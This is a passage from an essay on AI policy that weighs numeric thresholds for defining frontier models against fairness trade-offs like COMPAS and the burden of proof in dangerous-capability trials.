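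The Center for Data Innovation replies that frontier laws were never meant to cover discrimination and misuse of data. Those harms fall under other laws that apply to the use of a system, such as Colorado's statute on automated decisions and Illinois's amendments to its Human Rights Act. This is a good answer for one employer with a biased tool, but a weaker one for the ten employers, because the worst part of the harm appears only when someone looks at all of them together.

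Turning a legal term into a measure can also hide choices about values. Critics of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk label meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. When the groups' reoffending rates differ, a tool like COMPAS can't satisfy both ideas of fairness, so whoever sets it up has to choose between them.

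Tests of dangerous capabilities involve a similar choice about who has the burden of proof. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from AI, but it couldn't rule out a near tripling of success. On these data, the model fails if the developer must prove safety but passes if the regulator must prove danger. A technical annex may make this choice by specifying a statistical test, although legislators would probably have wanted to debate it.

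### Whether an imperfect test is better than none

One can accept nearly all of this and still prefer numerical criteria. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a class of products without some way to tell which products it covers. A flawed but usable threshold may prevent more harm than a perfect definition that officials can't apply.

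The argument is strong when the number is used only to decide who must report to a regulator, but much weaker when it is used to certify that a model is safe. Officials may stop checking a model once it passes a test, whereas a vague duty leaves people in doubt about whether it is safe. The argument also assumes that the only alternative is no test. A legislature could keep the number and require the regulator to publish an error table every year, with an explanation for each model on which the measures disagree.
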